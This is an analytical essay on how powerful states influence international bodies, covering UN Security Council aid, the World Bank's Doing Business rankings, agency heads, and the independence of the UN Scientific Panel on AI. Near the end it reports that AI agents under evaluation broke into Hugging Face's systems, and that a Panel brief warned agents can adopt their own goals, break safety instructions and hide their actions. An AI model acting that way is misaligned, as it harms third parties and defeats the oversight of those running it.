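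If the United States and China always opposed each other, nothing could pass at a quota of 76. At 70, the United States could win only with the support of the EU and both blocs, and China could never win, though it could stop the United States by persuading either bloc to object. Negotiators should therefore calculate the index and also test the voting rule against the alliances they expect. The index also gives a vote on the meeting's agenda the same weight as a vote on inspecting the largest data centre, although Stone's bargain predicts that a powerful state will most want control over votes like the second.

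### One state, one vote

Giving each state one vote removes the advantage of wealth or compute. ICAO's assembly works this way and decides by simple majority, as the US Senate Commerce Committee noted in a letter about Taiwan. But the rule can give people in different states very unequal voting power. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so one vote each gives a Tuvaluan roughly 140,000 times the voting power of an Indian. Taiwan's 23.5 million people have no vote. Even the IMF's weighted voting gave Tuvalu more than 50 times as many votes per person as the United States in 2012.

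Small states have a case for equal votes, since the treaty binds them as fully as it binds large states and they have few other ways to protect themselves. Some organisations have looked for a compromise. The satellite organisation Intelsat, for example, combined weighted votes with double majorities. But no distribution of votes can guarantee that the winners will give equal weight to the losers' needs.

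If the three states sharing 60 units of medical AI had one vote each, A and B could outvote C and replace shares by need with equal shares. A would gain 4,000 treatments and B 2,000, while C would lose 16,000. If votes were proportional to payment, A would have 70% and could decide everything alone. If they were proportional to the number of patients, C would have 60% and could take all 60 units, leaving 40,000 people in A and B with nothing.

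## Money, appointments, pressure and withdrawal

Governments appear to pay for the votes of elected UN Security Council members, even though each elected member has only about 1.7% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index. A state can exercise informal influence, meaning influence outside a body's rules, through money, pressure over findings, the choice of officials, the drafting of technical standards or a threat to leave. Researchers mostly infer this influence from patterns in aid and lending, and only occasionally see a body's internal papers.

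### Aid and loans for Security Council votes

A UN Security Council resolution needs the votes of at least four of the ten elected members, even if all five permanent members support it. The United States often wants all ten. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A poor country on the Council may care more about its next loan than about a distant war, so both sides can gain from trading a loan for a vote.

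In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) looked for such trades by comparing the aid each developing country received during its two-year term with what it received at other times. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as size or colonial history. American aid was 59% higher during a term, an increase of about $16 million for a typical country.

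Aid rose in the year a country was elected, stayed high during its term and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. This timing counts against the innocent explanation that a seat draws attention to a country's needs, since those needs had presumably not disappeared when the term ended. Kuziemko and Werker also sorted the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest years and nearly 170% more in the busiest. A country's growing prominence might win it both a seat and more aid, but it does not explain this pattern well, because countries campaign for seats years in advance and cannot know whether a crisis will come during their term.

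In *Foreign aid funnel?* (2016), Reynolds and Winters checked whether such results could be a statistical accident. They gave countries invented Council terms with plausible dates and compared the results with those for the real terms. The test largely confirmed the earlier findings.

When the United States offers aid for a vote, it is bargaining with its own money, although this may corrupt the Council, whose members are supposed to act for the whole UN. Using World Bank or IMF loans this way is more serious because that money belongs to all the members. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland examined these loans in three studies. *Global Horse Trading* (2008) covers who takes part in IMF programmes, *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) covers World Bank projects, and *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2013) covers the conditions attached to IMF loans.

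| What the study measured | Period | Difference for elected Council members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in IMF programmes, 197 countries | 1951–2004 | More likely to take part | Dreher and colleagues, 2008 |
| World Bank projects, 157 countries | 1970–2004 | More projects, but loans no larger | Dreher and colleagues, 2009 |
| Conditions on IMF loans, 101 countries | 1992–2008 | About 30% fewer | Dreher and colleagues, 2013 |
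| IMF and World Bank loans to members that always voted with the US | Up to 2015 | 51% larger in each case | Dreher and colleagues, 2021 |

The IMF pays out its loans in instalments and requires policy changes in return, such as a smaller budget deficit. An average programme had about eight conditions, and Council members had two or three fewer. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the loan and for American aid. But they could not measure how harsh the conditions were, and they found no clear difference in the overall number of policy areas covered. The treatment would be partial even if, as a critic of austerity might argue, Council members got the terms every borrower deserved, because equally needy countries without a seat did not get those terms.

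It is hard to prove from individual cases that a country traded votes for easier loan terms. Kenya voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 Security Council resolutions in 1997 and 1998. Its IMF programme at the time had an average of two conditions per quarter, while its other programmes averaged between 3.75 and 5.25. But that programme began in March 1996, seven months before Kenya won its Council seat, so Kenya's votes cannot easily explain the opening terms.

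The timing fits better for Zimbabwe. In 1992, while Zimbabwe was negotiating with the IMF, the United States reportedly threatened it with extra conditions if it voted against the US position on Iraq. Zimbabwe supported both resolutions and had to take only two steps before receiving its first payment, compared with an average of about eight. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later confirmed to the researchers that there was political pressure over important votes, but he did not recall using the IMF for it.

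The 2021 study went further by collecting the votes themselves, 36,550 of them on 2,530 proposals. Members that voted with the United States on everything in a given year received 42% more American aid and larger loans from both institutions, while members that voted against it even once saw no significant increase. For World Bank loans, however, the gap between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have affected both votes and loans, such as a new government that was friendlier to Washington and better at negotiating with lenders. They reduced this problem by comparing countries with similar voting records in the UN General Assembly.

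They also found that friendly countries got American aid, while less friendly ones got loans from the IMF and the World Bank, which American voters were less likely to notice. Jordan's American aid more than doubled when it joined the Council in 2014, while its loans from the two institutions stayed flat. Ecuador's president was critical of the United States, which cut its aid during the country's term in 1991 and 1992. But World Bank lending to Ecuador had jumped from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990, and it remained high in 1991. Abbott and Snidal thought powerful states value the appearance of independence in international institutions, and that appearance can also hide a favour.

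China may once have benefited from this kind of favour. According to an American congressman, the US administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the Council authorised force against Iraq in November 1990. China could have vetoed the resolution but abstained.

Most of this research concerns the United States, which has had the largest aid budget and the most influence over both lenders. Other governments also spend money to gain influence in the Council. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that states giving more aid are more likely to win a seat.

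The timing, the news coverage and the votes all suggest a trade, and together they are stronger evidence than a simple correlation. They are still only circumstantial evidence of capture, because nobody has matched a large set of American requests with the changes IMF or World Bank staff then made.

### Earmarked money

Kuziemko and Werker also looked at aid from UN agencies. It rose by an average of 8% during a Council term, too little to distinguish from no change, but by 53% in the busiest years. Among the five largest agencies, only UNICEF, the children's fund, showed a clear increase, of 63% in those years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and the agency consulted the State Department on some of its policies.

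The UNICEF result is weaker than it looks. Kuziemko and Werker made 15 comparisons, one for each of five agencies in three kinds of year. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance, so a single clear result among 15 is not surprising. They also point out that donors earmark some of the agencies' money for particular projects. The United States may have been sending its own money through UNICEF, in which case other donors lost nothing.

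Earmarked money changes a body's priorities only if there is enough of it. Suppose an AI body has $40 million in common funds, and its members want to spend half of the total budget on testing dangerous models and half on helping poorer countries use AI. One state then adds $20 million for testing only. The members can put $10 million of the common funds into testing and the other $30 million into helping poorer countries. Each purpose then gets $30 million, so the donor has enlarged the budget without changing how the body divides it.

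If the donor adds $60 million, the members can no longer correct the balance. Even if they put all the common money into access, testing gets 60% of the budget. More generally, let *C* be the common funds, *E* the earmarked gift and *s* the share of the total that the members want to spend on the donor's favoured job. The donor changes the division if

*E* > *sC* / (1 − *s*).

When the members want an equal split, this means any gift larger than the common funds.

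The poorer countries do not necessarily lose, since they would have had $20 million without the gift and can now have $40 million. But earmarked projects need managers, lawyers and office space, and if the common funds pay for these, less is left for everything else. When the gift comes up for renewal, staff whose salaries depend on it have a reason to keep the donor happy.

When a country openly gives money for work the treaty already provides for, it is engaging in ordinary bargaining, and often generosity. It would be more troubling if the United States paid only for tests of Chinese models, or China only for tests of American ones. Even if every test were honest, the published results would mislead, because readers would learn about the faults of one country's models and little about the other's. If such funding continued for years and made up most of the testing budget, it would meet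 the definition of capture even if no one had tampered with the findings.

### China's place in the *Doing Business* rankings

From the early 2000s, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads*, the Bank used the rankings to set terms or measure results for $15 billion of loans, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, campaigned on his country's improved score.

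In 2021 the Bank asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the data. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened to China's rank, drawing on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

In 2017 the Bank's managers were trying to persuade member governments to increase its capital. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that China's rank of 78th did not reflect recent reforms. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th because similar countries had improved more. On 16 October the team approved that draft for printing. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team's leaders to discuss how to raise China's rank.

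They considered several methods. Adding Hong Kong's figures would have lifted China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's figures would have helped other countries too, so it was no use. Finally, a few team leaders looked for data points open to reasonable dispute and changed three of them in China's favour. China rose seven places, back to 78th, which must have pushed seven other countries down one place each. One official said Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

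Few cases leave such a full record of the original draft, the pressure on its authors and the altered text. The Center for Global Development notes that two earlier internal reviews had also found manipulation. One concluded that neither the method nor any new information justified the changes. In the other, nine of the 15 team members interviewed told auditors they had felt pressure to manipulate data.

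It is less certain who was responsible. Georgieva, who was leading the IMF by then, said in a statement it published that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role (IMF 2021). She told IMF staff that she had asked the team to check the data but never asked it to make changes. Shanta Devarajan, the official who oversaw the team, also disputed WilmerHale's account and said that Georgieva had wanted China to get credit for its reforms without damage to the report's integrity. The Center for Global Development, where Devarajan is a fellow, points out that the investigators never claimed Georgieva explicitly ordered anyone to falsify anything.

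The IMF's board met eight times to decide whether to keep Kristalina Georgieva, according to MercoPress (2021), and concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. The board's members had their own interests in the outcome. By custom a European leads the IMF, and BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021) reports that European governments wanted the matter settled quickly. The board's decision therefore leaves the dispute over her role open and does not contradict the finding that World Bank staff improperly changed the data.

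The Bank plainly favoured China, but the evidence that China captured it is weak. Machen and colleagues said they were not suggesting that Chinese officials had acted improperly, since many governments lobbied over their ranks. The managers wanted China's support for the capital increase and seem to have guessed what would please it. They behaved much like the officials who move medical AI to State A just before its parliament votes on their budget. A powerful member can therefore benefit from a distorted finding without asking for it, and a rule against members instructing staff would not prevent this.

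Staff also raised Saudi Arabia's score in the 2020 edition so that it replaced Jordan as the most improved country. The Bank was selling Saudi Arabia advice under contract, and after a disappointing result the year before, staff had tried to build the rankings into that work. There may also have been pressure against China. The Center for Global Development cites a Bloomberg report that Kim's American successor, David Malpass, planned changes in method that would have lowered China's rank. The World Bank (2021) ended the rankings the day after the investigators submitted their report.

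### Choosing and removing the head

The head of an organisation decides who drafts its reports, whom it hires and which problems reach the board. A state that gets a sympathetic person appointed may therefore never need to give them instructions. If a state can remove an unsympathetic head, every successor also has a reason to avoid offending that state.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997. The organisation inspects chemical sites to check that states comply with the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. Its members renewed his appointment early and unanimously. In 2002 the United States demanded his removal, saying it had lost confidence in his management. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, and he believed the United States wanted him gone because OPCW inspections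 there would have weakened its case for war. That April, the members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, reports his argument that "loss of confidence" was too vague a reason and that the members had given in to political pressure. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the judges set the dismissal aside and awarded him damages. They found that the members had acted at "the insistent request of the United States". They also held that members may not dismiss a head whenever they like, because this would expose international officials to political pressure.

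The tribunal ruled in 2003, when the OPCW already had a new Director-General, and Bustani did not return. A *Casenote* on the judgment observes that the head of an international organisation is an employee but also has a wider role. The tribunal could compensate Bustani as an employee, but the United States already had the change of leadership it wanted.

The case is unusually good evidence of what a powerful state did and what resulted, but it does not establish that the United States captured the OPCW. Some of the 48 governments may really have lost confidence in Bustani, and the judges did not decide whether Iraq was the motive. Showing capture would also require evidence that the organisation's inspections or reports later shifted towards American interests.

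Critics of China have made a similar complaint about agency heads. Around 2020, Chinese nationals led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, including ITU and ICAO. A head's nationality is not evidence of partiality, and the same was true of UNICEF's American directors. To test for partiality, researchers would have to compare an agency's staffing, spending and decisions before, during and after a Chinese head's term, and check whether agencies with other heads changed in the same way. Kuziemko and Werker could not make that comparison for UNICEF because it had always had an American head.

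The Taiwan dispute suggests that the nationality of an international body's leader can be a poor guide to a country's influence there. Margaret Chan, whom China had nominated, led the WHO from 2007 to 2017. Taiwan's current exclusion from the World Health Assembly began only in her last year, after Taiwan's relations with Beijing had cooled. It continued under her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who is Ethiopian. China's influence on this question seems to have depended much more on its relations with Taiwan's government than on who led the WHO.

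### Writing technical standards

Technical standards specify how products should work, so that equipment from different companies is compatible or meets a common level of safety. Companies send engineers to the committees that write the standards, and a company that supplies the first draft can base it on its own products. Most standards are voluntary, but governments can make them binding by writing them into laws and contracts.

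Chinese companies such as ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom have proposed standards for facial recognition at ITU. Poorer countries often adopt ITU's standards because they have few experts to write their own, so an approved proposal could open markets to Chinese surveillance equipment. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) cites official Chinese figures showing that China filed 505 proposals with two other standards bodies in 2025, many of them related to AI and the internet. China also sought to lead the development of 285 international standards.

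These numbers measure effort rather than influence. Wong and Fedasiuk, who want the United States to compete harder in standards bodies, acknowledge a debate about whether China's growing role reflects real technical skill or an attempt to maximise volume. More useful measures would be how many proposals the committees accepted, how much they changed them first, and how much compliance cost foreign companies.

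American and European companies did much the same for decades and wrote many of the internet's standards. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, observes that the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. If that was legitimate leadership, then it is also legitimate leadership when Chinese engineers win an argument in committee.

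Submitting many proposals is ordinary bargaining, whichever country does it. A government would come closer to capture if its pressure made a committee drop the design the committee preferred on technical grounds. A facial-recognition standard could be harmful without any capture, if every government on the committee wanted to watch its own citizens more closely.

### Threatening to leave, and leaving

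A state can also demand a concession by threatening to leave. Whether the other members should give in depends on how much the concession costs them, how much they would lose by the departure, and how far giving in would make it less likely. Let *K* be the cost of the concession and *L* the loss if the state leaves. Let *p* be the chance that it leaves if they refuse, and *q* the chance that it leaves even if they agree. Giving in is worthwhile when

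(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *K*.

Suppose a state threatens to leave a body unless the other members make a concession. They would lose 20 if it left and 3 by conceding. If they think the state has a 40% chance of leaving after a refusal and a 10% chance after a concession, conceding reduces their expected loss from its departure by 6, so they should agree. The threat works even though the state would probably have stayed anyway. But if they think it has a 40% chance of leaving whatever they do, conceding gains them nothing. A government therefore has to make the others believe both its threat to leave if they refuse and its promise to stay if they concede.

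Threatening to leave is ordinary bargaining, since states are usually free to do so. It can become a means of capture if the concessions steadily pull the body away from its purpose. States do not always need to make the threat openly. During the World Bank's talks on new capital, its managers worried that at least one major shareholder would reduce its commitment, and this was part of the background to the change in China's rank.

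A state that has left has no vote or seat, and the others can no longer make concessions to keep it in. It can still bargain over the terms of its return, but the remaining members may adapt in the meantime, which reduces *L* and makes the state's membership less valuable to them.

The United States, the WHO's largest donor, left the organisation in January 2026, a year after giving notice. Members had prepared for the loss in May 2025, when they approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion originally planned, and raised their compulsory contributions by 20%. The cuts harm people who depend on the WHO's programmes. But compulsory contributions are harder to earmark than voluntary ones, so if members keep paying them, the next large donor may find the organisation harder to steer.

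Also in January 2026, the US government announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The 66 include the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which both work on digital policy. Basu notes that the American AI Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which is difficult to do from outside them. He reports that Chinese-backed companies, academics and government-organised groups are filling the gap.

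This is the account of one analyst, Basu, and it does not measure either country's influence before and after the exits. He also finds that developing countries have not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI, though many use Chinese AI products or attend its seminars. The exits ended the United States' formal influence in the organisations it left, but they do not show that China has captured any of them.

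The United States may also have gained some leverage over the bodies it has not left, because leaving 66 organisations at once makes its next threat to withdraw more believable. But if governments conclude that it will leave whether or not they cooperate, they have no more reason to give in than before.

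## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

In February 2026, a month after announcing that it would leave 66 international organisations, the United States voted against the appointment of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The appointment passed by 117 votes to 2. Two of the Panel's 40 members are American, and four work for large American technology companies. A country can therefore have influence over the Panel even if its government voted against it, and that influence depends largely on how the UN chooses the experts and who pays for their work.

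### Choosing 40 experts

Resolution 79/325, *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025, sets out how the UN chooses the panel's experts. The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates for the Assembly to appoint. The list must combine outstanding expertise with a balance of disciplines, regions and genders, and the Secretary-General must give due consideration to candidates nominated by governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality or independence, and members must keep that information up to date.

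Negotiators added most of these limits in the last few months. The June 2025 UN draft had hardly any of them, and the July draft still had no limit on nationality.

| Provision | June 2025 draft | July 2025 draft | Adopted text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Governments' nominations | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
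| Members with the same affiliation | No limit | At most two | At most two |
| Members with the same nationality | No limit | No limit | At most two |
| UN employees | Not mentioned | Barred | Barred |
| Military AI | Preamble recalls an earlier non-military limit | Excluded | Excluded |

The drafts do not show who proposed each change. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, explains some of the changes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, and a loose link for giving the Panel administrative guidance. Governments of the Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The restored line on nominations therefore looks like a concession to the developing countries, which did not get the link they wanted. Protection from big technology companies had wide support, which probably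 explains why disclosure became compulsory and why the July draft limited the number of experts from any one employer.

Oweke does not say who wanted the limit on nationality. The limit restricts only countries that could have expected more than two places, above all the United States and China, so nearly every other government had a reason to favor it.

The exclusion of military AI goes back to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the Panel, which covered only the non-military domain. The June draft recalled this, and the July draft turned it into an explicit limit on both new bodies. Neither draft shows whether a military power insisted on the change. The limit applies to every state alike, so exchanging the names of the states would not change it. But it spares the states with the most advanced military AI an independent assessment, and the interests of the people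 those systems endanger matter as much as anyone's. The limit is also awkward to apply, because an army and a hospital can use the same model. The resolution keeps autonomous weapons out of the Dialogue's remit, but Tanner and colleagues report that Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on them when he opened the Dialogue in July 2026.

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that several UN bodies and the ITU reviewed the candidates. Officials therefore narrowed the field to 40, and governments voted only on the complete list. This stops a hostile government from striking out a single expert, but it leaves the decisive choice to the Secretary-General's office rather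 than the Assembly.

The limit on nationality is weaker than it looks. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists two people under the United States and two under China. But it gives an American university or company as the main affiliation of ten members, eight of whom are listed under other countries, including Senegal, Iran and Latvia. Nobody from outside China has a Chinese affiliation. A foreign professor at an American university may depend on American research grants, though they do not take orders from the US government. The explanation is probably innocent, since American institutions hire much of the world's AI talent. Still, many governments, the United States among the first, would probably have objected to a list with ten members from Chinese universities and companies.

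### The vote and the American objection

The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States did not ask for a vote on it, though it asked for one that same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics.

The United States took a different position when the list of experts came up on 12 February 2026. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, requested a recorded vote and stated a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". According to the UN's summary of the debate, she called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Euronews also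 quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. China and Russia voted in favour.

The American objection is weak as a description of the resolution, because the Panel may not prescribe policy and neither body can make binding rules. It makes more sense as a worry about what might come later, since other governments could cite the Panel's findings to justify restrictions on American companies. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and therefore the most to lose from such restrictions, and Lovelace's reference to strategic competition suggests that her government was considering relative gains. Voting openly against a body is a member's right and has nothing to do with capture. China's vote in favour does not prove that it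 was disinterested, since China often finds support among developing countries at the UN and benefits from a respected forum there.

The supporters argued that shared scientific guidance would strengthen sovereignty. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay regretted that anyone had called a vote and said that developing countries needed impartial scientific guidance to design their own national policies. A government with no AI specialists has to rely on what companies and larger states tell it, so a common assessment could make its decisions more independent. Spain, which along with Costa Rica had helped steer the negotiations, said that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

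Some supporters had reservations too. Britain asked the experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Ukraine had other reasons to object because it is at war with Russia, but his job is the kind of interest that the disclosure rule covers. Because the vote was on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39.

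### Governments and the final text

Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC's work than in the Panel's. Oweke's comparison, the resolution and the UN's description of the Panel together show the stages at which governments take part.

| Stage | IPCC | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Governments appoint it | The 40 members elect it |
| Topics | Governments help define the questions | The Panel chooses within its mandate |
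| Working rules | All member states decide | The Panel decides |
| Final text | Governments review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Members sign off, with no UN approval |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year |

The IPCC is more exposed to government pressure than the Panel overall, and most exposed at the end, when the scientists have finished and delegates can press for weaker wording in the summary. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call this summary the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. But delegates from many countries watch each change, and readers can compare the summary with the underlying report, for which the experts remain responsible. Approving the text line by line also commits governments to it, which makes it harder for them to dismiss later. The United States has made no such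 commitment to the Panel's findings.

The Panel is more exposed before it starts writing, when UN officials choose its members, and again when its mandate comes up for review. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, and the Assembly can reconsider the mandate during its 82nd session, which opens that September. Members who want the Panel to continue therefore have a reason to avoid antagonising governments in the report on which governments will judge it. A finding that experts leave out for this reason would be much harder to trace than a sentence that delegates delete at the IPCC.

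The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended releasing reports as preliminary drafts once a working group had approved them. Anyone could then see what changed between the draft and the final version.

### Donors, employers and the secretariat

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the report did not establish the Panel's independence from either industry or states. The report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth, but not how much each gave, whether in money or in kind, or on what conditions. Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April, but readers cannot tell whether hosting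 was Spain's whole contribution or a small part of it.

Neither the United States nor China is among the named donors, so neither has the leverage over the Panel that a large contributor would have. The missing amounts still matter, because enough earmarked money can shift a body's priorities. Tucker and colleagues would prefer donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's support is tied to a particular report.

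The UN requires Panel members to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its members' declarations in full and to have a committee that can tell a member to step aside. They say the gaps are not evidence of capture.

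Declarations would be especially useful for the four members who work for large American companies: Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Maximilian Nickel (Meta) and Silvio Savarese (Salesforce). The limit of two members per affiliation does not restrict them because each has a different employer, even though these companies share some interests, such as avoiding costly safety rules. The same scrutiny should apply to Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese laboratory, since a published declaration would show whether he still has a financial interest in the company.

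There is also a case for including people from industry, because they know things about how companies build and test their systems that outsiders often cannot find out. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies draw on private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. For example, a company scientist could explain how developers test a model without helping to write the finding on whether those tests are adequate.

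In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in a British news outlet, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's *FAQ* does not contain the admission that the headline attributes to the UN, and says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the Panel's advice impartial. The UN's release on the Panel's first thematic brief does not contain the admission either, but the release came out four days before the article and could not have responded to it.

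Acknowledging a conflict of interest would not imply that it had changed a finding. The Assembly required disclosure because experts in such a commercial field were likely to have conflicts. The public still needs to know which members have conflicts and whether those members took part in the relevant decisions.

Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on the many UN agencies that work on AI. The UN says that this office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate. Governments had envisaged that the secretariat would provide only administrative and logistical help, but the UN now also lists "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" among the secretariat's tasks.

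The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. This rules out open control, but staff who prepare background material can still influence what busy experts read. Because UN agencies compete for AI mandates, self-promotion by an agency is a more likely danger here than a takeover by a great power.

### The Panel's defence

The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, defended the Panel before the General Assembly on 19 June. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the session. Ressa distinguished interest in the Panel's work, which she considered healthy, from interference. She said that members update their disclosures continually, work under confidentiality arrangements, and strictly limit who can attend meetings or see documents. Some of these safeguards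 conflict with what the critics want, because the confidentiality that keeps lobbyists out also prevents the public from verifying their exclusion.

According to Bengio, the members formed seven working groups, and any member could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. At the end, nobody could veto the majority's view, but each member could refuse to endorse the report and have the disagreement recorded. No member did so.

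The lack of recorded dissent is hard to interpret. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report smooths over disagreement and notes only that "no member endorses every point". If so, every member disagreed with something, but readers cannot see who objected to what. They would prefer the report to set out the competing views with the evidence for each.

The co-chairs have also given different accounts of how much agreement a finding needed. Bengio told the Assembly that the report sometimes kept to points on which a sufficient majority agreed. At a press conference on 1 July, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The difference affects how much influence the four company employees have. Under majority rule, they hold 10% of the votes and can decide only close questions. If every finding needs the agreement of all 40 members, any member can hold out for weaker wording. Ressa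 acknowledged that consensus pulls findings towards the centre, and told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Both co-chairs refuse to recommend policy. When a reporter asked on 1 July whether an international body should examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role. He argued that they would politicise its work and damage its ability to present evidence. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila". The resolution requires this restraint, and India asked the Panel to observe it strictly.

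The refusal helps the Panel stay neutral between governments, but it does less to make it impartial, because the experts still have to choose which problems to study. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the unequal effects of systems already in use, an emphasis that resembles the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the Panel to explain how it ranked its topics.

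Other critics doubt that the report is as apolitical as its authors intend. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already a political judgment. McNeil also reads the report as proposing a Global AI Fund, which would be hard to reconcile with the co-chairs' refusal to recommend anything. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to how the report describes responsibility for AI but approves of a passage that traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

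The Panel's first thematic brief gives some evidence of how the Panel treats a powerful company. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

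Any attempt to shield OpenAI from criticism failed in this case. The brief is weaker evidence of how the Panel would treat Google DeepMind and Meta, which employ Panel members and compete with OpenAI. A better test would be an equally serious incident at one of those companies, or at a Chinese one. Even then, the Panel can assess only what it finds out. Tucker and colleagues note that it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, so a company that hides its failures could be judged more favorably than one that reports them, whichever country it is in.

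The case that either great power has captured the Panel is very weak by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The Panel's stated purpose is to give evidence-based assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its critics have identified choices that may depart from that purpose, but nobody has shown that American or Chinese pressure caused them. American influence would probably come through employers and research funding, since Washington opposed the Panel. Chinese influence would more likely come through the General Assembly, which controls the Panel's mandate. China works closely with the developing countries' bloc there.

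### Capacity-building and safety

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN spent six months consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

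China has an interest in that result. In February it asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Chinese companies gain when poorer countries adopt their models. The United States has a similar interest, and its delegate in Geneva emphasised adoption and economic growth. Discussing either subject leaves less time to discuss limits on the two countries' leading companies.

But the ranking can be explained without great-power pressure. Developing countries make up more than two-thirds of the UN's membership, so they can decide what governments as a group put first. Their bloc had asked for capacity-building throughout the negotiations, and when the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq warned on the bloc's behalf that flexibility in the talks did not mean giving up that demand. Most of these governments would probably have given the same answer even if neither China nor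 the United States could reward or punish them, so the ranking reflects a shared need rather than capture.

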